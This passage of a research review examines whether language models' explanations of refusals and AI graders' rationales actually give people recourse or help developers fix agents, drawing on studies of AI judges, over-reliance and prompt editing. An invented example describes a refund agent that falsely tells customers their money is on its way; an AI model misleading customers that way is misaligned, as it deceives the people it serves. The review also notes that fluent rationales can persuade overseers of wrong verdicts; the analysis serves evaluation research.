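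The experiment used 60 refusals from each system, half with a single reason and half with several. Twenty models explained them, from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Each model saw the rules, the request and the decision, and in the basic version of the prompt it wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 141,750 explanations across all versions of the prompt.

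Another language model then listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program computed whether changing them could reverse the decision. The model could make errors in listing the facts, but in a check of 200 explanations, a person's labels led to the same result 95% of the time.

### When correctness stops being informative

Arunkumar used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well an explanation's correctness predicts its usefulness, meaning whether it gives recourse. AUROC is the probability that a signal scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

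The signal here is a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation cites a reason that the rule system actually reported. For a check of this kind,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of useful explanations that pass − share of useless ones that pass).

For the 11 small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters), useful explanations of refusals with one reason passed the correctness check 86 percentage points more often than useless ones (AUROC 0.93). When refusals had several reasons, useful and useless explanations passed at nearly the same rate (AUROC 0.49).

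On refusals with several reasons, 88% of Gemma-3-12B's explanations cited a correct reason, but only 23% gave recourse. Better models had this problem too. When models reasoned before answering, 93% of their explanations gave recourse, but checking whether an explanation was correct couldn't identify the 7% that didn't.

The number of facts an explanation cited was a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.75. Explanations that covered two or more reasons in full gave recourse 75% of the time, compared with 49% for those that covered exactly one. Part of this follows from the definition, since an explanation that covers every reason must give recourse. The finding about correctness doesn't follow in the same way, because models could have named all the reasons whenever they named one.

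### Stronger models and harder refusals

Stronger models did much better. On refusals with several reasons, explanations from the five frontier models gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23% to 70% for the small ones. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

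| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every reason | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row covers only 34 refusals, in which an applicant would have to change 4.5 facts on average. That is a lot to fit into a short note. More reasoning helped some frontier models but not all. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% in this row, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

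### Asking for every reason

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. This raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B went from 23% to 84%. Frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. Small models' explanations became longer, citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant to the refusal.

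Asking three small models exactly what the applicant would need to change did not help. Recourse validity changed by between −6 and +2 points. This is a little surprising, because developers would naturally ask a grader that question. A model may stop at the first problem it finds when asked for a change, but keep looking when asked for all the reasons.

Removing the limit of two to four sentences also raised the share of explanations that gave recourse by 10 to 25 points when the same three models addressed the applicant directly. When Arunkumar gave the models the full list of reasons computed from the rules and asked them to explain each one, an average of 95% of their explanations gave recourse.

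Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, found that a similar request helped much less. They asked six models to apply written rules to cases and to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence. The share of correct answers with incomplete justifications fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 40%. Their standard is stricter in one respect, because a justification can omit required grounds and still contain enough to reverse a decision. Arunkumar found that 23% of explanations with recourse validity were incomplete by that standard.

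### Advice followed to the letter

Under recourse validity, an explanation gets credit if any change to the facts it cites would work. Arunkumar also tested what happens when an applicant does exactly what the explanation advises. A model extracted each proposed change, such as a new value for a fact, and the program reran the case with only those changes.

Three small models were given this test with the prompt that asked what would need to change. Between 81% and 86% of their explanations proposed something the program could carry out, but the advice got the request approved only 17% to 21% of the time. Between 25% and 34% of the explanations had recourse validity. The advice worked in 59% to 64% of cases when the explanation had recourse validity, and in at most 2% when it didn't.

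So under this prompt, a fix almost always had to involve every reason to work, and it often failed even when it did. Thirteen models, including two frontier ones, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Their advice worked as written 8% to 56% of the time, while their recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%. Nobody has checked by hand how accurately the extracting model identified the proposed changes, so these rates are less certain than the others.

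### Asking AI judges about the outcome

A developer usually has no program that can compute recourse validity, so Arunkumar tested whether an AI judge could replace it. Three models each rated 2,800 explanations of refusals with several reasons. They saw the rules and the facts of the case, and they gave each explanation three scores from 1 to 5:

- whether its reasons were true of the case;
- whether changing exactly the facts it named, and nothing else, would get the request approved;
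- how good it was overall for the person refused.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: true reasons | AUROC: acting on it would work | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Each AUROC measures how well the judge's ratings separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. The judges accepted most of the reasons as true, but their truth ratings poorly predicted whether acting on the explanation would work.

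The question about the outcome worked very well with GPT-6 Luna and much less well with Qwen3.8-27B. Without the exact program as a reference, a developer could not have told from the ratings which judge to trust. The high AUROCs for overall quality may be inflated, because the judges had just answered the question about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 explanations again with one question at a time, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97.

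The cases were also tidy, with at most ten facts and a complete set of rules. Zhao and colleagues used longer material, including contracts and the rules for basketball trades, and asked 15 AI judges and three other scoring models to identify incomplete justifications. Among correct answers, the best AUROC was 0.57. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the most reliable explainers in Arunkumar's experiment, reached 0.56 as a judge. The tasks differ in several ways, so no single factor explains the gap, but 0.97 is probably too optimistic for a judge working from messy documents.

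### A constructed example: one failed test with two causes

Suppose the shop's refund agent from the earlier example has a second fault besides the refund tool's empty replies. Its system prompt contains an old instruction to end every refund conversation by confirming that the money is on its way. Assume that either fault alone is enough to make the agent mislead the customer. This case is invented, but it has the same structure as the housing refusal.

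| Refund tool | Old instruction | Result when the payment processor times out |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty reply | Present | False confirmation |
| Returns an explicit error | Present | False confirmation |
| Returns an empty reply | Removed | False confirmation |
| Returns an explicit error | Removed | Agent reports the failure |

The grader's rationale correctly cites the empty reply. The developer repairs the tool, updates the simulated version in the test and reruns the audit. The agent now receives an explicit error but still follows the instruction, and the grader gives it the same bad score.

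The developer may conclude that the rationale was wrong and undo the repair. If they then remove only the old instruction, the test fails again. A team that tries changes one at a time and keeps only those that improve the score would reject both halves of the correct fix.

Changing one detail of a transcript and rerunning the grader has the same weakness. If two details are each enough for a bad score, changing only one leaves the score bad, so neither appears to matter.

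If the agent misleads the customer only when both faults are present, fixing either one stops the failure but leaves the other fault in place. A developer needs to know whether the failure requires both faults or just one, and can't learn that from a rationale that cites one true cause.

Benefits applicants and developers running safety tests also want different things. An applicant only wants the rule system to change its decision, whereas a developer wants the agent to stop misleading customers, and the grader's verdict is only evidence of whether it has. A rationale that blames the agent's tone can therefore have recourse validity, because changing the tone would change the verdict, and still lead to a superficial patch. A more useful test for developers is whether changing what the rationale cites would stop the behavior itself.

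### Evidence from failed AI agents

Some researchers have begun testing diagnoses of AI agents by carrying out the proposed repair. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a small system in which two agents sent numbers to a third that combined them. They corrupted one or both messages, then restored them separately and together to find the smallest repair that worked. In eight of the 24 cases, both messages needed repair. Testing one message at a time found the correct repair in none of those eight, and a language model that only read the log also found none. Testing both messages together found all eight. The agents ran on a tiny model and the researchers planted the faults, so the study confirms that the problem can occur in AI systems but not how common it is.

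*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used a more realistic setting, a simulated retailer whose agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen models read the full records of 62 failed runs and, for each run, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes recovers without help, they subtracted its success rate after repeating its own action from its success rate after the new one.

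The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For five of the 62 failures, no model proposed a fix that worked. In one run, nine models proposed sending a corrected email at the second-to-last step, and the agent succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five attempts. It had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

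Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as the other models, which resembles the usual practice of scoring a diagnosis against a label. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking by successful repairs. GPT-6 Astra came first for agreement and eighth for repairs, though the 13 models' repair results were too close to rank reliably. Agreement was still informative, since choosing the most popular step was associated with an average gain of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other steps. However, these interventions rescued single runs, whereas a developer has to change the agent so that future runs succeed.

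Graders such as Petri's read a finished transcript and don't test whether a fix works. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Labeling rules can also lose information. When a failed run has two causes, *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for robots that carry out experiments, records only the earlier one that would have been enough to cause the failure by itself. This keeps the statistics consistent, but a developer who reads the label doesn't learn about the other cause.

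### How far the result applies to AI graders

The models in Arunkumar's study explained decisions made by a separate program with written rules, but an AI grader explains its own verdict, and nobody can list all the reasons behind that verdict. Two other studies examined models that explained their own decisions.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate the risk of 100 synthetic prompts from 1 to 5 and to name the three kinds of risk that most influenced each rating. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. The researchers deleted one passage at a time and checked whether the rating changed. In 25.8% of responses, deleting an uncited passage changed the rating more often than deleting the least influential cited one. The models mentioned jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and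 requests for illegal advice had more effect on their ratings.

These were real AI safety judgments, which makes the study more relevant to graders than the housing case. But the study counted any change in the rating, even one point, so it doesn't measure whether acting on the cited risks would turn a failing prompt into a passing one. Deleting one passage at a time also can't detect risks when each is enough on its own to keep the rating high. The researchers partly addressed this by keeping one risky passage and deleting the others to see whether the rating stayed the same. By that measure, GPT-5.4 left a more influential passage out of its explanation in 25% of responses without reasoning and 3% at high reasoning effort.

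Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then to change the person's details so that the prediction would reverse. With no other instructions, the models' edits reversed their income predictions 97% of the time but were much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, their edits worked only 36% of the time. A developer who asks a grader for the smallest change that would make a transcript pass may therefore get one that is too small. All seven models are now old, and Arunkumar cites later work in which larger models did better.

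Removing the text of the rules also lowered Gemma-4-31B's recourse validity from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. A grader that reads only a transcript is in a similar position because it sees what the agent did, but often not the tool's code or the settings that produced the behavior.

Unlike applicants, developers can also inspect the code, and they can run a second test in minutes, whereas a second application may take a family months. AI failures are also often probabilistic. If the agent misleads customers in nine runs out of ten, removing one of two causes might reduce that to six. The developer would see some progress, while a family that fixed one of two problems would see only another refusal. The proposition assumes that each reason guarantees the outcome, so it applies only loosely to such cases.

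Arunkumar's experiment had six language models, rather than people, act on the explanations. The models played the applicant and chose which facts to change in 120 refusals. When given one correct reason, they chose changes that touched every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96%, depending on the model. People might be more suspicious of a single reason, or they might rely on it as much as the models did.

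## How people respond to explained and unexplained AI judgments

A developer who reads a grader's rationale must first decide whether to believe the verdict. Researchers have studied that decision for years, usually by showing people an AI's judgment with or without an explanation and then scoring the people's own judgments. The participants don't repair anything, and most aren't developers. But the experimenters control what each person sees, and the accounts of practitioners using AI graders lack that control.

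### Judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic

In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) gave 232 people in the United States a task that AI graders often do. Each person saw 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the final reply in each was toxic. Participants earned $3 plus ten cents for every correct answer. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large pool of human annotators.

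Each conversation came with an existing label from one group within that pool, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree. For seven conversations, participants saw only this label. For another seven, they also saw general features of the text, such as explicit insults, which the HypotheSAEs method had picked out without considering the label. For seven more, they saw the label and an explanation from ComplLLM, a language model trained to point out what the label had missed. Each explanation included a pattern in the reply (such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative"), a short excerpt and a sentence explaining the pattern. For the remaining seven, they saw the label and another AI model's prediction, toxic or not toxic, with no explanation. The order of the four conditions varied at random.

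| Shown with the conversation and existing label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| General text features | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| ComplLLM's explanation | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| AI prediction without explanation | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

People did about 13 percentage points better with the explanation than with the prediction alone, and they did no better with the prediction alone than with no help. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a comparison that looked good by chance.

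The experiment doesn't measure what a rationale adds to a verdict, though, because no condition gave people both. One condition gave them only a verdict and another only a reason, whereas a developer normally gets both from an AI grader. The explanations also came close to giving the answer away. ComplLLM had learned from the majority votes which patterns mattered, and a reader who sees "promotes violence" next to a reply can guess the label. The quoted excerpt may also have helped by directing people to the right words. The general text features didn't help at all, so written observations about a reply aren't enough on their own.

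The low accuracy is also puzzling because the existing label matched the majority vote 84.7% of the time across the whole dataset. If the 28 conversations were a typical sample, participants could have scored about 85% by copying the label, but those who saw it scored about 50%. Either they overruled a label that was usually right, or the label was wrong unusually often in this sample. The same applies to the bare prediction, which Guo and colleagues consider the most informative help offered. If the prediction was as accurate on these conversations as on the rest, the participants' main problem was ignoring correct AI judgments rather than accepting wrong ones.

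The paper doesn't settle this, because it doesn't report how often people followed correct predictions and how often they followed incorrect ones. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer, but the paper doesn't report the results.

The explanations helped some people much more than others. In the fitted model, the benefit averaged 0.45 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between participants. If the benefits follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about one person in six did worse with the explanations than without them.

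### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and developers decide whether to accept each one. These invented figures show how many decisions they get right:

| What developers see | Grader right (80) | Grader wrong (20) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 76 |
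| Verdict and rationale | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80 |

With the rationale, the developers' overall accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but they catch only 4 of the grader's 20 mistakes, down from 12. They could have reached the same 80% by accepting all of the grader's judgments without reading them.

If g is the share of verdicts that are right, R is the developers' accuracy on those verdicts and W is their accuracy on the wrong ones, then

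overall accuracy = g × R + (1 − g) × W.

In this example, the rationale raises R by 15 percentage points and lowers W by 40, so overall accuracy rises only if g is above 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%. With a grader that is right 60% of the time, the same rationale would lower the developers' accuracy from 72% to 65%. If a study reports only overall accuracy, its result may therefore mostly reflect how accurate its AI was.

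The simplest measure of over-reliance is 1 − W, the share of wrong AI verdicts that people accept. Under-reliance is 1 − R, the share of right verdicts that they reject. Neither figure shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind, since some people would have made the same mistake on their own. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point to a measure by Schemmer and colleagues that addresses this by recording each person's answer before they see the AI's. It counts how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

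A good AI grader makes few mistakes, so researchers may have to plant some to study how people respond to them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with 12 people who had teaching experience. These experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI grader's score and rationale for each quality and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

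The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with the AI's help. This comparison excludes the planted errors, and the AI was within a point of the reference score in 80 of the 86 remaining cases, so the result mostly shows what happens when the grader is right. The improvement may also be overstated, because the researcher who settled the reference scores had seen the AI's commentary.

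Dong and colleagues tested how well the strength of the experts' agreement with each AI score separated sound scores from planted errors. The AUROC was 0.77, where 0.5 would be chance. The experts did not accept everything, but they found some of the planted errors as convincing as sound scores.

This setup resembles an AI grader's report more closely than the toxicity experiment does, since the experts read a score and a rationale together. But they revised their scores, not the videos, and because they never saw a score without its rationale, the study can't show whether the rationales made them better or worse at catching errors.

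### Arguments for and against the same answer

A rationale could help people notice something relevant or simply persuade them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. They chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for it was that bedrooms are quiet and private, and its argument against it was that people often share them.

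People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings:

| Answer | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, social | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Incorrect, social | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Correct, general | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Incorrect, general | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People found incorrect answers more plausible after reading arguments for them, but found correct answers, which they already considered highly plausible, less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that seeing someone argue for an obvious answer makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Language models given the same arguments rated correct answers as more plausible.

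The drop might only reflect a difference between two groups of participants. The ratings without arguments came from the team's previous study, and the ratings with arguments were new. If the new participants used the ends of the scale less, ratings would fall for correct answers and rise for incorrect ones, as they do in the "For" column. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't have this problem, because both sets of ratings were new. Reading the argument for an answer instead of the argument against it changed the answer's rating by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, depending on the type of question and answer.

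That is a large effect on questions that people can answer from everyday experience. GPT-4o wrote persuasive text for whichever side the researchers requested, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Arguments against an answer also moved ratings more than arguments for it. A safety grader's rationale usually argues against the system under test, so false alarms might be more persuasive than false reassurance. This experiment didn't test that, and it included no AI verdicts.

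### Explanations that raised both accuracy and confidence

*LLM4Trust* reports a more encouraging result. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, studied whether language models can predict how much one member of an online network trusts another, given a graph of who trusts whom. As part of this work, 20 volunteers with no background in the subject made 12 such predictions. Each question appeared twice in a volunteer's questionnaire, once by itself and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 29% and confidence by 25%. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the first figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.)

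This compares well with the experiment described earlier, in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers and explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. The researchers also hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, which at least kept volunteers from copying it without looking at the reasoning.

But the design doesn't distinguish volunteers who understood the reasoning from those who merely adopted its conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning usually leads to one answer, so a reader can often work out the hidden conclusion from the last visible step. No condition showed the model's answer without its reasoning, which would have revealed how much people gained just from learning the answer. Volunteers also saw every question twice, and the paper doesn't give the order. If the explained version usually came second, some of the gain could have come from practice.

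Splitting the results by whether the model was right would have helped a great deal. In the main experiments, the three models that supplied the explanations were right about 67% of the time on this network. If the 12 questions were typical, about four of the explanations each volunteer read supported a wrong answer. If volunteers did worse on those four questions than they did without explanations, the explanations were persuading them. If they did as well or better, the explanations were probably helping them think. Twenty volunteers would give about 80 such answers, enough to detect a large effect.

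### From image highlights to written reasons

An older experiment used a task closer to a developer's work. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breed a model had predicted for each, and a map highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model.

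Some of the models were defective. One had learned from mislabeled photographs, and another had lost part of its training when the researchers reset some of its weights. The testers mostly rejected these models, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong and seldom because of the highlights.

A third model had learned to rely on the background of the photographs. Explanations ought to expose this kind of fault, because such a model can give correct labels for a bad reason. In a separate test, the highlighting methods did put weight on the background. Most testers reported that the highlights weren't where they expected, but they were less decisive about this model than about the other defective ones. The background-reliant model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three highlighting methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model.

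All the testers saw highlights, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that most people recognize dogs, and that testers might depend less on the labels in an unfamiliar field. An AI grader's rationale states its point in words, and a sentence saying that the model identifies breeds by the image background is harder to misread than a highlighted patch of lawn.

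But a written explanation can be just as clear when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. They relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong. Jain and colleagues cite this study and an earlier one by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations arguing both sides reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct answers.

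Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have since run a larger study with a system much like an AI grader. The system checks a sentence written by Google's Gemini by splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and rating the sentence. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters' majority vote.

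The researchers gave people ten versions of the AI's output on those difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's explanation, label and confidence together, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI rated the other sentences and people with this assistance rated the difficult ones, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance.

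As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them toward an answer made them less accurate. Developers may read hundreds of reports from the same grader and know their own system well, so a study with one session and inexperienced participants could overstate how useful rationales would be to them.

These results are another reason to treat a rationale's citations separately from its stated reasons. In Petri's reports, the numbered messages without the judge's score or argument would be the equivalent of the search results and quotations. But people in the DeepMind study were deciding whether a sentence was accurate, which a quotation can often settle, while a cited message can show that an agent misled a customer without showing why.

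### When checking is worth the effort

Some explanations reduce over-reliance on AI and others don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier. If the task is already easy, the explanation saves little effort. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task, people will ignore it and accept the answer.

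Vasconcelos et al. conclude from their experiments that over-reliance on AI is at least partly a strategic choice. When the task was hard, people who saw explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they offered a bonus for doing the task properly. People were also willing to give up money for an AI with more understandable explanations.

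A simplified version of the account shows how it might apply to a developer. If checking would reveal any mistake, it is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong verdict.

Suppose 10% of a grader's verdicts are wrong and a needless fix wastes three hours. A developer who accepts a verdict unchecked then loses 18 minutes on average. If checking means reading a long transcript for 40 minutes, the developer reasonably accepts the verdict. If the rationale cites message 14 and the developer can check it in two minutes, checking is worthwhile. If the grader writes only that the agent was evasive, the developer still has to read the whole transcript to check the verdict. When a needless fix would waste ten hours, the average loss from accepting rises to an hour, and even the full transcript is worth reading.

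A rationale can also discourage checking by making the verdict seem more certain. If a developer is persuaded by fluent prose that the chance of a mistake is only 1%, the expected loss falls to 1.8 minutes, and a two-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. The same rationale can therefore make checking quicker but also make it seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the rationale contains something specific to check.

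Designers of grading tools could show the cited messages first and hide the score and argument until the developer has formed a view. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. The experts in *EduPanel* worked this way, which may be one reason they caught as many planted errors as they did. However, this approach takes more of the developer's time.

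### From believing a verdict to choosing a fix

These experiments all score people's judgments, such as whether a reply is toxic or a model is fit for sale, but a developer who judges correctly still has to choose a fix.

In the refund example, a developer who believes the rationale about the agent's confident tone has accepted a correct verdict. Under the measures of reliance above, that would count as a success, even though the developer then makes a superficial patch. To detect this kind of over-reliance, researchers would need to know the true cause of the failure and record whether people accepted a false explanation.

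Conversely, a developer who disputes the deception score might still follow the rationale's citation to the empty reply and fix the tool.

Trust in a verdict mainly affects whether and how urgently a developer acts. It may also affect how long they investigate, since someone who feels sure of the diagnosis has less reason to look for a second cause. People who revise a model's prompt can come to agree with the model as they work, and confidence also matters for programmers. In both cases, researchers can also examine the changes people make.

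The choice of fix depends more on what the developer believes about the cause. Adebayo's testers could reject a model for mislabeling dogs even if they had no idea how to repair it. For the model that relied on backgrounds, a developer would need to know about that reliance before thinking to retrain it on photographs with more varied backgrounds. An explanation could therefore do little to help people judge whether a system is faulty and still be essential for repairing it.

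## Prompt writers who did and did not see the model's explanations

The participants in those experiments only gave judgments. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) asked 20 people to improve an AI system's instructions and showed only some of them the system's explanations.

GPT-4o sorted tweets about COVID into five classes, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Participants used a spreadsheet to describe the task and write rules for each class, and they could add example tweets with the labels they wanted. GPT-4o then labeled a sample of tweets, and participants reviewed the results and revised their instructions. Everyone made at least four revisions in a session of about one and a half to two hours.

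The title refers to the lack of an answer key. Participants tried to get GPT-4o to match their own sense of each tweet's sentiment, and each labeled 50 tweets by hand only at the end. The researchers then ran each version of a person's instructions on the 50 tweets that person had labeled. Accuracy is the share of those tweets for which GPT-4o gave exactly the person's label.

Random assignment determined which participants could turn on the explanations and whether each participant received 10 or 50 tweets per round. GPT-4o always gave a label and then an explanation, so hiding the explanation from some participants did not affect the labels.

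### Accuracy with and without explanations

| | Saw explanations (8 people) | Did not (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first prompt | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy at end of session | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| People whose accuracy rose | 2 | 7 |
| Squared error of first prompt | 0.608 | 0.898 |
| Squared error at end of session | 0.680 | 0.905 |
| People whose squared error fell | 4 | 5 |
| Agreement among hand labels (kappa) | 0.333 | 0.193 |

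Squared error gives large misses more weight, so calling an extremely positive tweet negative adds much more error than calling it positive. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People who saw the model's explanations did worse on accuracy. Between their first and last prompts, their correct answers per 50 tweets fell by a little over one on average, while the other group's rose by a little over one. The results for squared error are less clear. The average error grew more in the group with explanations, but half of that group improved, compared with 5 of 12 in the other group.

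The participants as a whole barely improved either, from 54.2% to 54.6%. The prompt optimizer DSPy didn't reliably do better when the researchers gave it the participants' own examples. Perhaps a short set of instructions couldn't bring GPT-4o much closer to these people's judgments than it already was. If so, the experiment had little chance of showing that explanations help.

### Whether the explanations moved the people

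He et al. suspect that the explanations drew people toward GPT-4o's view. The experiment measures accuracy as agreement between a person and the model, so accuracy can rise either because the instructions bring the model closer to the person's view or because the person moves toward the model's.

The hand labels suggest that some people did come to judge the tweets as the model did. Those who had read explanations agreed more with one another about the 50 tweets, as they would if they had all picked up the model's way of labeling. The gap in kappa is large compared with the reported spread within each group, though the study reports no significance test for it. Agreement within a group doesn't establish agreement with GPT-4o, but the group with explanations also matched GPT-4o more often at every stage, including with the first prompt.

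He and colleagues treat that early advantage as luck, because participants wrote the first prompt before seeing any labels or explanations. But the hand labels used to score that prompt came at the end. If the explanations had changed how participants read the tweets, they would agree more with GPT-4o under almost any sensible prompt, including their first. So the 59.0% may not be a true starting point. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 8-percentage-point gap is about two standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in 20.

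This possibility also changes what the later fall in accuracy means. Suppose a participant first thinks that tweets about panic buying are extremely negative and writes a rule saying so. After reading several explanations that describe such tweets as merely negative, the participant agrees and labels them that way by hand. If the old rule is still in the prompt, it lowers the accuracy score, even though it matched what the participant wanted when they wrote it.

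Having participants label items before the session would have helped to settle the matter. Each participant's own judgment was the standard, so a separate group couldn't provide it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which tests how suggested labels affect annotators, could take its standard from annotators who saw no suggestions. He and colleagues recommend that people label 50 to 100 items before they start prompting, and that the tool then hide those items and show only signals such as accuracy. A developer could similarly decide how a system should behave on a set of cases before reading any grader's rationale.

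### Whether chance could explain the difference

The difference in who improved could easily be due to chance. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 2 of 8 against 7 of 12 would occur about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups).

The groups also started with 10 people each. One person with access to explanations switched them off after the first round, and another never used them. He et al. counted both with the people who had no access. That makes sense for describing who read explanations, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, since people who decline explanations may differ from those who want them. For example, they may be more independent-minded, which would also lower the kappa of the group they joined.

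The study doesn't report whether these two people improved. If both did, the original groups would be at 4 of 10 with explanations and 5 of 10 without, which is hardly a difference. If neither did, they would be at 2 of 10 and 7 of 10, which is still just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

The paper tests whether accuracy and squared error changed across revisions within each group, but not whether the groups differed from each other on these measures. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point per revision for the people without explanations (p = 0.027), and the paper reports no significant trend for the people with explanations. But a trend can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two trends don't differ significantly, particularly with groups of 12 and 8 people. The paper also ran eight such tests, which makes one p-value of 0.027 less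 surprising.

The groups' different starting scores may also help explain the results. In both of the experiment's comparisons, the group with the lower first score improved more. The ten people who reviewed 10 tweets per round began at 56.4%, and three of them improved. The ten who reviewed 50 began at 52.0%, and six improved. Seeing more tweets may help, but a group that scores high at first partly by luck will also tend to score lower later.

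The experiment is weak evidence that the explanations made people's edits worse. It is somewhat better evidence that the explanations influenced what people wanted from the model, but either result could be due to chance.

### What the rule edits measure

He and colleagues also measured how much people rewrote their rules. They joined all the rules in each version into one text and compared it with the next version in two ways. Edit similarity depends on how much a person would have to retype to turn one version into the other. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of their meanings.

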